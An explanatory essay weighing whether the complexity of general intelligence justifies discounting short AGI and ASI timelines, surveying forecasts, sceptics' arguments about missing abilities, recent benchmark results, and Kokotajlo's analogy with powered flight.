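# Should the complexity of AGI and ASI be a reason to discount short timelines?

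## What the question asks

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do, at least as well as a competent person. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that clearly surpasses the best human experts at nearly all of that work. Several companies are trying to build both, and forecasters disagree by decades about when anyone will succeed, partly because they disagree about how much complexity matters. "Short timelines" are forecasts that put much of the probability on AGI or ASI arriving within about five years of December 2026. Some people think these forecasts should be discounted because general intelligence is very complex and researchers have often underestimated that complexity. Others reply that the brain's complexity is weak evidence about how hard it is to build intelligent machines, and that recent AI forecasts have mostly underestimated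 progress.

Different groups define AGI and ASI differently. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) places AGI at roughly the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. Its ASI would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from a small forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, sets a lower bar for ASI, which must be much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. An AI that only matched human experts at every task would fall somewhere between AGI and ASI as *From AGI to ASI* defines them. Two people who both expect "ASI in 2032" may therefore be predicting quite different systems.

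### A timeline is a distribution

A timeline is a probability distribution over the year in which AI reaches a stated milestone. People often shorten it to a single date, which causes trouble because different dates can summarize the same distribution.

A hypothetical forecaster gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2028, 50% by the end of 2031, and 80% by the end of 2040, with the remaining 20% for later or never. If the probability is spread evenly within each period, starting from the end of 2026, then 2027 and 2028 get 15% each, each year from 2029 to 2031 gets a little under 7%, and each year from 2032 to 2040 gets about 3%. The most likely single years (the mode) are 2027 and 2028, but the median, the point by which AGI is as likely as not to have arrived, is the end of 2031. This forecaster could write a scenario set in 2028 and still think that AGI will probably come later.

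The gap between mode and median is normal for this kind of forecast. AGI can arrive very late but not before today, so the distribution has a long tail on the late side, which makes the median later than the mode. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) had such a gap when they published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI becomes superhuman within a few years. In November 2025 they added a note clarifying that 2027 had been their most likely year at publication and that their medians were somewhat later.

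### Four meanings of complexity

The word "complexity" covers at least four things in this debate, and an argument that works for one of them may fail for another.

"Complexity" can refer to the intricacy of the brain. A human brain has tens of billions of neurons and far more connections between them, and neuroscientists are a long way from fully explaining how it works. Much of the dispute is about whether the complexity of this one generally intelligent system also constrains every other system that could have general intelligence.

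People also call AGI complex because it may have many separate requirements. It may need long-term memory, the ability to learn on the job, reliable planning and a dozen other things, and researchers would have to get every one of them working. The longer the list, the more likely it is that one missing item will delay AGI.

Hidden difficulty, by contrast, consists of the parts of a problem that become visible only after somebody has solved earlier parts. A team that gets a robot to cross a laboratory floor may discover only then how much harder a wet staircase is. A list of requirements drawn up in advance would not include such a difficulty. A forecaster can still allow for it without knowing what it will be, as builders do when they add a contingency to an estimate.

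Computational hardness is a precise mathematical notion. It describes how fast the number of steps needed to solve a problem grows with the size of the input, even with the best possible algorithm. If each added item doubles the steps, fifty more items multiply them by about a quadrillion, and no faster chip can make up for that. Hardness in this sense has little to do with how intricate something looks. For example, the rules of chess fit on a page, but perfect play on larger and larger boards is provably hard.

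### What a discount does to a forecast

Discounting a forecast means moving probability from earlier years to later ones because of something the forecast left out or underweighted. If a forecaster already allowed for unpleasant surprises in reaching 30% by 2028, lowering that number because of unpleasant surprises counts them twice.

Complexity might shift the invented forecast later, for instance by doubling every waiting time, or it might widen the forecast in both directions around the same median.

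| Chance of AGI | By end of 2028 | By end of 2031 | By end of 2040 | Later or never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original forecast | 30% | 50% | 80% | 20% |
| Shifted later (every wait doubled) | 15% | 33% | 57% | 43% |
| Widened in both directions | 35% | 50% | 70% | 30% |

If all of the work turns out to take twice as long as it looked, the waits in the forecast should be doubled. The chance of AGI by the end of 2028 then halves, and the median moves from 2031 to 2036. If people instead learn that they know less about the difficulty than the forecast implied, the forecast should be widened. Widening raises the chance of both a very late arrival and an early one, although there is less room on the early side because no probability can fall before the present. So a person who argues that intelligence is too complex for anyone to predict has given a reason to widen the forecast. To justify a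 discount, they also need to argue that the errors run mostly in one direction.

Bayes' rule is the usual way to calculate the size of a discount. A prior is the probability someone gives a hypothesis before considering a piece of evidence. A likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if that hypothesis is true than if its rival is. Multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio gives the new odds. In the invented forecast, the prior for AGI by the end of 2028 is 30%, or odds of 3 to 7. Suppose some fact about complexity is twice as probable if AGI comes later than if it comes by then. The odds become 3 to 14, or about 18%. If the fact is equally probable either way, the ratio is 1 and the forecast stays at 30%.

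Difficulty can also be measured in computing power. Effective compute is the computing power used in training multiplied by the gain from better algorithms, since an algorithm that needs a third of the computation has the same effect as three times the hardware. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows each year by a factor of 1.5 from cheaper hardware, 2.5 from rising investment and 3 from better algorithms. They round the product, 11.25, down to a factor of ten, or one order of magnitude, but warn that the true rate could be significantly larger or smaller. At tenfold growth a year, a forecaster who underestimated the compute needed for AGI by a factor of 1,000 would predict it three years too early, provided the growth lasts and more compute can supply what is missing.

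### What forecasters expect now

The AI Futures Project, whose members include some of the people behind *AI 2027*, has some of the shortest current timelines. In their *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 10, 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. That milestone is well past AGI and close to ASI. They also expect a superhuman AI researcher at some point in 2027, meaning AI that a lab would rather use without any human researchers than use the world's best human researchers without AI. This forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows development by much, and it rests largely on a new estimate of how far AI already speeds up AI research. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had put only a 50% chance on such a researcher before 2029.

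*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field for the research organisation RAND, found that prediction markets and models that extrapolate from computing power now have central estimates for AGI in the 2030s. Some credible forecasters, including leaders of the main AI laboratories, expected it within one to four years. The review defines AGI as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level, but the forecasts it covers do not all use that definition.

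Ege Erdil, a former researcher at the research group Epoch AI, gives a much later forecast. *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) gave a median of about 20 years to the full automation of remote work, or around 2045, and a chance of about 30% that it happens within ten years. The essay dates from April 2025, so it doesn't account for later developments in AI. Most of the gap between Erdil and the AI Futures Project is a disagreement about the pace of progress. Their different milestones explain little of it, because the AI Futures Project's milestone, beating top experts at virtually everything, is if anything a harder test of ability than doing all remote work. However, Erdil's 20-year figure also depends partly on how long it will take to build enough computing capacity to do the world's remote work.

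Panels and surveys of experts give still later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a panel questioned in April and May 2026. The panelists forecast when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. AGI meant a commercial system that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in it, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this happens before 2100 and, if it does, a 25% chance that it happens by 2039 and a 50% chance by 2050. Multiplying these gives overall chances of 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050, so the year of even odds is somewhat after 2050. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record in forecasting contests, gave a median of 2047, also on the condition that it happens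 before 2100.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the largest survey of AI researchers. It was published in October 2025, but its 2,778 respondents answered in October 2023, which is a long time ago in this field. Some forecast "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others forecast "full automation of labour", the point at which machines could do the same for every occupation. Each respondent gave probabilities for three years, and Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average forecast for high-level machine intelligence was a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. For full automation of labour, it was 10% by 2037 and 50% by 2116.

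These two medians are 69 years apart, but they should be close together. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. Both questions told respondents to consider only what is feasible and to ignore adoption. The gap therefore shouldn't reflect the time needed for economic deployment, which Sarma and colleagues describe as a requirement for full automation of labour, along with capability. Grace and colleagues say they do not know the cause, but they note two differences. The people asked about occupations had first worked through several specific jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and only the question about tasks asked respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption.

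Wording had a large effect within a single question too. Researchers put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence 17 years away when asked to name the year, but 34 years away when asked for probabilities at fixed years. Quoting one median from this survey as the view of AI researchers leaves out most of what they said. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, advises against reducing such a forecast to one median year. His analysis combines the questions about tasks and occupations and gives a range, from a 20% chance by 2048 to an 80% chance by 2103.

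The forecasts also change quickly. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier, and the median for full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier. The 2023 survey is not the most recent in the series, because Katja Grace, who leads the project, ran another in 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*.

An argument for discounting short timelines properly applies to forecasts like those of the AI Futures Project or the laboratory leaders. It does not obviously apply to a median of 2047 or 2116, because the researchers who gave those answers may already have allowed for complexity, perhaps generously. Better definitions will not settle the matter either, since Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about when AGI will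 come.

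## The case that general intelligence is harder than it looks

People who want to discount short timelines often start by pointing out that the more closely scientists study a hard subject, the more they find to explain. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and Mark Greaves called this the "complexity brake" in *The Singularity Isn't Near*, an October 2011 article for MIT Technology Review. They were answering the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected exponential progress in technology to produce machines far more intelligent than people by 2045. Allen and Greaves argued that faster chips would not be enough, because somebody would also have to write the software, which would require a deep scientific understanding of cognition.

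This understanding gets harder to extend as it grows. Each advance requires more specialized knowledge and more complicated theories, and some force scientists to revise ideas they thought were settled. The brain is an extreme case. *The Complexity Brake*, by the economist Arnold Kling, reprints a passage that contrasts a computer's billions of identical transistors with the brain's circuits, each of which evolution and experience have refined separately. A neuroscientist who understands one circuit therefore can't assume that the next works the same way. In an extract in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), Allen and Greaves accept that the brain is finite and that researchers must eventually reach the end of its complexity, though not in the foreseeable future.

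AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* (2015) lays out Allen and Greaves's argument that researchers could get the software for general intelligence by understanding the brain, copying a brain, or building something equivalent from scratch. Copying also requires understanding, because a scan doesn't show how the parts behave. Building from scratch avoids neuroscience, but Allen and Greaves thought that the complexity that slows neuroscience slows AI research too. According to AI Impacts, the argument's weak point is that it includes no measurements of how fast either field is moving or how far it has to go. Without those numbers, the argument doesn't show that the singularity will come after 2045.

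Science also doesn't always get more complicated. Kling thinks complexity slows research on cancer and the economy too, but one of his readers objected that the world was hopelessly complex until Newton simplified it. Another reader replied that Newton had uncovered complexity nobody knew was there.

Language models have weakened the premise that the software requires a deep understanding of cognition. Engineers built them by training large networks on enormous amounts of text, without a scientific account of how people think or a full account of how the networks work. A defender of the complexity brake can still argue that the remaining steps require an understanding that the earlier ones didn't. Kurzweil disputed a different premise, replying that the brain's design is far simpler than its wiring.

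### Why people misjudge what is hard

Other arguments hold that people misjudge which abilities are hard to build. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers can fairly easily match adults at checkers or intelligence tests, but that it is difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility, a contrast now known as Moravec's paradox. He attributed it to evolution, which has refined sensing and moving for a billion years, whereas deliberate reasoning is a thin, recent addition. Because people see and walk so well that it takes them no effort, they assume these abilities are simple.

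In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell lists four fallacies that lead to overconfident forecasts. One is the assumption that what is easy or hard for people is also easy or hard for machines. Her example is that researchers at Google DeepMind described the board game Go as one of "the most challenging of domains". Go is challenging for people, but the psychologist Gary Marcus pointed out that charades, which children play, would be much harder for a machine because it takes acting, language and a sense of what other people are thinking. Mitchell also counted conversation among the hardest challenges for machines, but it no longer is one. Moravec's own examples, walking and grasping, have less bearing on AGI if the term covers only cognitive work.

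Another fallacy is to treat narrow and general intelligence as one continuum, so that every advance counts as a step toward AGI. People said this of the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering system Watson and OpenAI's language model GPT-3. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called it the "first-step fallacy", a term he took from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. Dreyfus's brother Stuart compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree made progress toward landing on the moon.

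Dreyfus's comparison fits Deep Blue, whose methods led to better chess and not much else. It fits GPT-3 less well, because later language models, with far more training, write software and carry out long chains of reasoning. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic's model Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. This doesn't show that language models lead all the way to AGI, but they have progressed much further than Dreyfus's comparison suggests.

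Mitchell takes the name of her next fallacy, "wishful mnemonics", from the computer scientist Drew McDermott. In 1976 he complained that programmers gave parts of their programs names like "UNDERSTAND" and then believed that the programs understood. He suggested calling such a part "G0034" and seeing whether anybody was still convinced. Mitchell finds the same mistake in the names of tests. When software beat people on a test with "reading comprehension" in its name, news outlets ran headlines saying that computers were better than humans at reading, although the software could score well by picking up statistical patterns in the questions. The warning holds up well and applies equally to tests that machines fail.

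The last fallacy is that intelligence is all in the brain. Mitchell's example is an estimate that 10^15 operations per second is probably enough to match the brain, given the right software. The estimate leaves out the body. She cites research on embodied cognition, the view that human concepts grow out of perception, action and emotion, and she doubts that anyone can separate reasoning from these. She may be right about humans, but this is the weakest of her four arguments for forecasting AI, because a system with no body has now helped settle one of the most famous problems in mathematics.

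### Problems that reveal themselves gradually

Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, made an early version of the argument from hidden difficulty in his essay *The Singularity Is Far*. He compares great intellectual goals to mountains in fog. Mathematicians eventually proved Fermat's Last Theorem, but for centuries even the best of them could say little about how far away the proof was. Aaronson adds that the more distant a goal is, the more likely people are to discover on the way that it was the wrong one.

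Uncertainty about how much work remains before AGI means there could be less than expected as well as more. According to Mowshowitz, Aaronson reacted to the AI-written proofs of autumn 2026 with capital letters and swearing, so some achievements were evidently closer than they looked. Uncertainty alone would therefore widen a forecast without shifting it.

Supporters of a discount expect forecasts to err toward optimism, because progress exposes new work. A self-driving car has to stay in its lane before it can get far enough to meet a fire crew blocking the road. Cancer researchers needed drugs that killed tumour cells before they could learn that a drug that worked for one patient often failed for another, and that cancer was many diseases. In problems like these, the estimate of the remaining work can grow even while progress is fast. A forecaster who compares today's AI with today's list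 of what AGI requires will be too optimistic, because the list will have grown by the time AI can do everything now on it.

Tasks that researchers discover along the way could multiply the total work. If they discover five more tasks for every ten they finish, ten visible tasks become 10 + 5 + 2.5 and so on, or 20 in total. If they discover eight more for every ten, the total is 50, and if they discover ten or more, the work never ends. The delay also depends on how quickly the pace of work is increasing. If a project expected to take three years turns out to involve five times as much work, it takes fifteen years at a steady pace, but just over five years if the pace doubles every year.

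Supporters of this argument acknowledge that a particular task may turn out not to need general intelligence. Many early computer scientists assumed that a machine would have to think to play chess well, but programs learned to do it by searching through enormous numbers of moves. Language models later passed school and professional exams that seemed to require careful reasoning, partly by drawing on a vast store of knowledge. So a person who accepts the argument should expect AI to become capable of individual tasks suddenly while AGI remains some way off.

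The argument that general intelligence is harder than it looks allows for early success on particular tasks. This is reasonable, but it makes the argument hard to test. If such success is about equally likely whether AGI is near or far away, it should barely change the forecast. A better test is whether researchers keep finding new obstacles, and how long each one lasts.

### The shrinking advantage

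Erdil bases an economic argument on Moravec's paradox. The closer a task is to what brains are good at, the smaller the machine's advantage. Brains did not evolve to do long division, so machines easily beat them at it. Computers are perhaps billions of times faster than people at arithmetic and about 1,000 times faster at translation. In April 2025, they were less than ten times faster at agentic tasks, in which an AI takes many steps on its own. Erdil's example was OpenAI's Deep Research, which searches the web and writes reports.

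If this trend continues, the first AI systems able to do all remote work will need at least as much computing power as the brains of the people who do it now. Erdil uses the same figure that Mitchell criticizes, 10^15 operations per second for one brain. By that estimate, all the Nvidia data-centre chips in the world at the end of 2024 had about as much computing power as four million brains. If chip prices keep falling at the present rate and the world spends $10 trillion a year on computing, total capacity would reach about ten times that of all human brains in 20 years. Erdil's median rests partly on this calculation.

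Erdil acknowledges that AI also has an advantage people lack, since a company can train a system once and run as many copies as it can afford. But in 2025 this had not made AI unusually productive. AI companies earned roughly $10,000 a year for each top-end chip in use, about as much as the world economy produces per person.

The argument is much stronger against forecasts of full automation than against forecasts of AGI. A machine that did nearly all cognitive work as slowly and expensively as a person would still be an AGI, and its developer would need only enough chips to run a few copies.

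### What machines still lack

Sceptics also name abilities they think AI lacks and won't gain from more computing power alone. The lists differ, but generalization, hierarchical planning, data efficiency, continual learning and reliability appear on many of them.

The evidence has changed most on generalization, the ability to cope with situations unlike those in training. In Mitchell's view, a machine that had really learned something could use it in different contexts, and in 2021 machines often couldn't. ARC-AGI-3 tests something close to this by putting an AI into small game-like worlds without instructions, where it has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan. When the test came out in March 2026, people solved these games reliably while the leading models scored under 1%, according to Particle.news' *ARC-AGI-3 Launch Exposes Sharp Gap Between Humans and Top AI Models*.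 The leaderboard of ARC Prize, which runs the test, shows GPT-6.2 at 100% in November, with Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 above 97%.

Those scores depend heavily on the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and memory. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. With a harness that also preserves its reasoning between requests, it scored 99.9%, at a cost of $19,000. That cost fits Erdil's expectation that AI is expensive at the edge of its abilities. Hamza Faisal (2026) points out in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2's perfect score also needed the harness that preserves reasoning.

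On the same leaderboard, a smaller model, Inkling 2 Small, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier test made of static puzzles, but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3, which is made of games. Doing well on the puzzles was almost no guide to whether a model could handle the games. But the leading laboratories overcame this difficulty in eight months.

A second set of games gives a closer comparison with people. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) contains 20 text games with hidden and often absurd rules. In one, a player wins promotion by stealing a colleague's lunch, and hard work doesn't help. Agents played each game five or ten times without any change to the underlying model. The best combination, Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's own harness, reached an average peak score of 81.8. The best human record in each game averaged 84.3, but that is a very demanding standard because each record is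 the best of 21 to 30 students. Averaged over all attempts, the agent scored 62.3 and those record-setting students 53.5. The students varied their strategies more. After a bad round, the top three players in each game set a new personal best in the next round 33% of the time, compared with 22% for the agents.

Li and colleagues also tested whether agents had learned the rules or only the moves. They changed the characters or layout before each attempt but kept the underlying rule, and measured how many points an agent gained per attempt.

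| Agent | Same game each time | Appearance changed each time |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, general-purpose harness | 4.10 | 3.51 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max, general-purpose harness | 3.16 | 3.57 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, general-purpose harness | 4.90 | 2.23 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, general-purpose harness | 3.72 | 1.78 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's harness | 2.51 | 2.71 |

Sonnet 5 learned less than half as fast when appearances changed, which is the failure Mitchell described. Opus 5 slowed only a little, and Qwen didn't slow at all. GPT-5.6 Sol slowed by half in one harness and not at all in the other, so the model wasn't the only cause. The claim that AI can't transfer what it learns to new situations no longer holds for the best systems, at least in games, though it still holds for many weaker ones.

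Hierarchical planning means dividing a large goal into smaller goals, and those into smaller ones again. In a game about a haunted inn, Opus 5 worked out which rooms were safe for which guests, but it gave rooms away as guests arrived and left a later guest with nowhere safe to sleep. On its next attempt, it held rooms back. A much larger example is Claude's first proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which ran to 17.4 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Anthropic then used Claude to cut it to 76,000 lines. A system without any hierarchical planning probably could not produce such a proof.

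Agents plan less well when nothing checks their steps. In September 2026 the trade publication R&D World described agents that worked on research questions for six days with budgets of $3,000. They wrote code and ran experiments competently, but they kept pursuing weak hypotheses, and reviewers rejected their papers. A proof checker rejects a bad step at once, whereas a researcher may need days to learn that an idea wasn't worth trying. Agents can now plan long pieces of work, so the remaining objection is that they are still poor at choosing which work is worth doing.

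The sceptics are right that training uses data inefficiently. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found that a small language model needed about 230 billion words to reach a modest command of grammar. A child encounters about 100 million by the age of 13, roughly 2,000 times fewer, but the comparison is loose because children also see, touch and talk to people. Part of the gap may come from poorly chosen data. In *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models* (2026), a tiny model trained on 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words), with a small change to the data, scored 78.9% on one grammar test. A model more than 500 times larger, trained on over 15 trillion tokens, scored 49.6%. However, the test covered only one grammatical construction, and the researchers had adjusted the tiny model's data to help it.

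Once trained, though, the agents in Li and colleagues' games picked up unfamiliar rules within ten attempts, much as the students did. Expensive training matters less if a developer pays for it once and then copies the result, but it matters more in work with little data, where a system must learn from a few cases it couldn't have met in training.

According to *Are we in a continual learning overhang?*, researchers often name continual learning first when they say what AI still lacks. Continual learning is the ability to learn from experience on the job without losing older knowledge. Developers train a model and then freeze its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) explains that such a model learns nothing from its conversations with users. Developers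 can't just leave training switched on, because new training overwrites old knowledge, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Researchers first saw it in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* describes it as equally inevitable in today's large models.

Engineers get around the problem by storing experience outside the model, which can help a great deal. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 tripled when OpenAI let it keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). Stored experience also has an advantage over human memory. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), records that one model built up from feedback at work also helped other models, so an organisation could pass one agent's experience to the rest. But looking something up is different from absorbing it. *Measuring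 the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs* introduces a test of that difference, including whether a system can combine a new fact with what it already knows and drop an outdated belief.

Specialists disagree about how serious the problem is. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, says in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* that language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence. He believes an agent must keep updating what it knows because the world is far more complex than any agent. But he calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". Sutton has co-founded a company to build agents that learn this way, so he has a stake in both claims. The objection is still literally true, because deployed models generally do not update their own weights, but nobody has shown that AGI requires them to.

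*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) seems to show how far AI agents still have to go. It gives them 120 series of five professional assignments, in which later assignments build on experience from earlier ones. An agent has to pass each assignment to reach the next. The best system, Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's harness, passed 47.7% of assignments and completed 23.3% of the series, even with feedback and a second try after each failure.

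McDermott's warning about names applies here, because the low scores may reflect unreliability as much as an inability to learn. A system that never gets better or worse, and has a 75% chance of passing any assignment it reaches, would complete 24% of the series and pass 46% of all the assignments, since each failure keeps it from reaching the later assignments in that series. Opus 5's results were very close to these.

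Unreliability is the objection that has held up best. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in 2023 that if language models turned out to be an economic disappointment, unreliability would be the most likely cause, although he didn't expect them to disappoint. Small chances of failure at each step add up over a long piece of work, but the overall chance of failure falls quickly as each step improves. A system with a 95% chance of completing each assignment would complete a series of five 77% of the time. But greater intelligence doesn't automatically bring greater reliability. Mowshowitz (2026), reviewing GPT-6.2 Astra in *AI #197*, judged it more intelligent than its predecessor but less useful in many ways.

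### Do the critics move the goalposts?

Optimists' standard reply to lists like this is that critics name something machines can't do, machines do it, and the critics name something else. Progress in conversation, unfamiliar games and long proofs gives this reply some support. Mowshowitz goes further and argues that it is wrong to assume AI will do only a fixed list of things.

Changing a test can also be an honest correction. Chess proved to be a poor test of general intelligence, because a program could beat the world champion and do nothing else. Optimists have had to correct their tests too. Allen and Greaves gave, as an example of human understanding, the inference that a tightrope walker must have excellent balance. In a 2011 discussion of their article, *Why the singularity is hard and won’t be happening on schedule*, a reader wrote that by the time AI could infer this, strong AI would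 probably not be far off. Language models have been making such inferences for years, yet forecasters still disagree by decades about when AGI will come.

The complaint is fair when critics refuse to say in advance what would change their minds. ARC Prize did say, by publishing ARC-AGI-3 while the best models scored below 1% and keeping the test in place as their scores approached 100%. Critics who thought learning in unfamiliar worlds was the missing ability should now expect AGI sooner than they did in March 2026. If they have since identified another missing ability, they should explain why it is likely to take longer than eight months to develop.

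Continual learning is a reason to discount short timelines, since catastrophic forgetting has persisted for more than 35 years. The discount should be substantial if AGI requires models that can rewrite their own weights without losing what they have learned, and much smaller if better notes and records are enough.

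## The case that the brain's complexity is almost no evidence

People who list what AI still lacks usually compare it with humans and take each difference as a sign that AGI is far away. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later helped to write *AI 2027*, rejected all arguments of this kind in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* in January 2021. He argued that the brain's complexity, mysteriousness and efficiency are almost no evidence that powerful AI will be hard to build. He was writing about "transformative AI", which usually means AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. AGI would count, but so might something narrower, such as very powerful research tools.

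### Why the brain would look complex anyway

Suppose that AGI requires only a simple neural network ten times the size of a human brain, trained for ten times as long as a person learns. Kokotajlo thinks human brains would still look exactly as they do now, and he gives five reasons.

The most general reason to discount the brain's complexity is that evolved things are hard to understand even when a simple machine can do the same job. Before the Wright brothers, people watched buzzards glide without flapping and guessed that the birds were drawing some lifting essence from the air. Engineers still don't have a complete theory of flapping flight, though they can build planes. Animals also do better with a small brain full of clever shortcuts than with a larger, simpler one, because a brain ten times larger would use ten times the energy, slow the animal down and make birth even more dangerous.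 They can't easily make up for a simple design with more learning either. A childhood ten times as long would leave much more time to be eaten, so instincts that work from birth are safer.

Evolution also needs almost no extra resources to find shortcuts like these, because natural selection already acts on variations in millions of animals over millions of generations. Kokotajlo's last reason is that an animal with a powerful brain and no built-in drives might be very capable but never reproduce. Much of the brain's intricacy may therefore exist to make people want food, sex and company, and add little to their intelligence.

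If Kokotajlo is right, people should expect to find a complex brain whether AGI is near or far, so finding one barely changes the forecast. It must still be slight evidence that AGI is further away, because finding a simple brain that engineers could copy would have made AGI seem much closer. The evidence is slight because anyone familiar with other evolved organs would already have thought a simple brain unlikely.

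None of this is a positive reason to expect AGI soon. For that, Kokotajlo turns to aeroplanes.

### The evidence from flight

Kokotajlo presents the dispute as a conversation between two characters, Shorty and Longs. Shorty thinks the size of a neural network and how long it trains matter most. Once developers can train a network as large as the brain for as long as a human lifetime, Shorty expects them to work out the remaining details within a few years. Longs replies that brains and artificial networks learn differently, that brains need less data, and that nobody knows which differences are important.

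Kokotajlo then sets the same conversation in the late 1800s. Shorty says that people will fly soon after engines produce as much power for their weight as a bird's muscles. Longs objects that birds flap, soar and steer in ways that nobody understands. Longs was right about birds, but people built aeroplanes anyway. Kokotajlo's graph shows that engines' power per kilogram rose over the years, and that powered flight arrived at about the time they matched bird muscle. He concludes that insight and experiment determined who invented the aeroplane but had little effect on which decade it came in.

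Kokotajlo's explanation is that extra power makes the design problem easier. He doesn't claim that making a bad design bigger will make it work. Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine would have stayed on the ground even with an engine a hundred times as powerful. But with engines that good, somebody could have flown a crude rotor craft without any of the Wrights' insights. Kokotajlo expects larger networks and longer training to make AGI easier to design in the same way.

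Kokotajlo guessed that power-to-weight was the key variable before he had any data. Halfway through his first draft, he looked up the Wrights' engine and found that its ratio was close to that of bird muscle. He hired a research assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, to collect figures for other engines, but Nanjajjar couldn't find the power or weight of many of them. Most of the steam figures are for whole locomotives, which understates the engines' power-to-weight, and the figure for birds comes from a single species. Kokotajlo doubts that these problems change the overall picture, but he describes the precedent as weak evidence. He wanted somebody to study other cases in which people tried to build something that nature already had. He thought that if flight turned out to be typical, that would be strong evidence for short timelines.

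"Weak" seems right. Kokotajlo made his guess before seeing the data, but he already knew that people had learned to fly and when. In 1895 it was much less obvious which variable to watch, and the Wrights thought the main unsolved problem was control. In 1903 Samuel Langley, an American astronomer, tested an aeroplane whose engine had roughly four times the power-to-weight ratio of the Wrights' engine. It crashed into the Potomac River twice, the second time nine days before the Wrights flew. So a good engine wasn't enough. But the case also supports Kokotajlo, because the knowledge Langley lacked delayed powered flight very little.

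Other attempts to match nature have had mixed results. Some bacteria take nitrogen from the air with an intricate enzyme that works at ordinary temperatures. In the early twentieth century, Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch did the same with a metal catalyst, high heat and enormous pressure, decades before biochemists worked out the enzyme's structure. This is what Kokotajlo would predict. By contrast, there is still no fusion power station, although the stars show that fusion is possible and physicists knew by the late 1950s that they had to keep a fuel hot and dense enough for long enough. They have made huge progress on that measure, and in December 2022 an American laboratory got more energy out of its fuel than its lasers had delivered to it. Physicists knew the right variable, but they couldn't tell from it how long the rest of the engineering would take.

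Flight and nitrogen fixation were also easier than AGI in that engineers wanted only one result from each. An aeroplane doesn't have to land on a twig or find its own food, and nobody has built a machine that does everything a bird does. AGI has to do nearly all the cognitive work that people do. If one general ability to learn produces most of the others, engineers may only have to reproduce that ability, and the comparison with flight is a good one. If planning, memory and judgement each need a separate design, building AGI is more like building a machine that does everything a bird does.

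By one measure, developers have already reached Shorty's milestone. Kokotajlo deliberately left open how to calculate it, and when he wrote, the largest network was about a thousandth the size of a brain. Suppose a brain performs 10^15 operations per second, the same rough figure that Erdil uses. Thirty years is about a billion seconds, so thirty years of learning takes about 10^24 operations. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 20 times as many to train GPT-4, which it released in March 2023, so the "few years" that Shorty allowed for working out the details are running out. The test is rough, because estimates of the brain's computing power differ by factors of a thousand or more, and a milestone based on the number of connections would come later. Still, it counts slightly against the flight analogy that AGI didn't arrive in 2023 or 2024.

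### Repairing the argument from complexity

Kokotajlo thinks sceptics can repair their argument by showing that AGI probably needs a particular property of the brain. They also have to show that researchers won't find that property fairly soon after they have enough scale, whether by ingenuity, by borrowing from biology, by automated search, or by making networks so large that the problem gets easier. It isn't enough to say that the brain has the property, that the property matters to how the brain works, and that nobody knows how to give it to a machine, because all of that would be true of many properties even if AGI were a year away.

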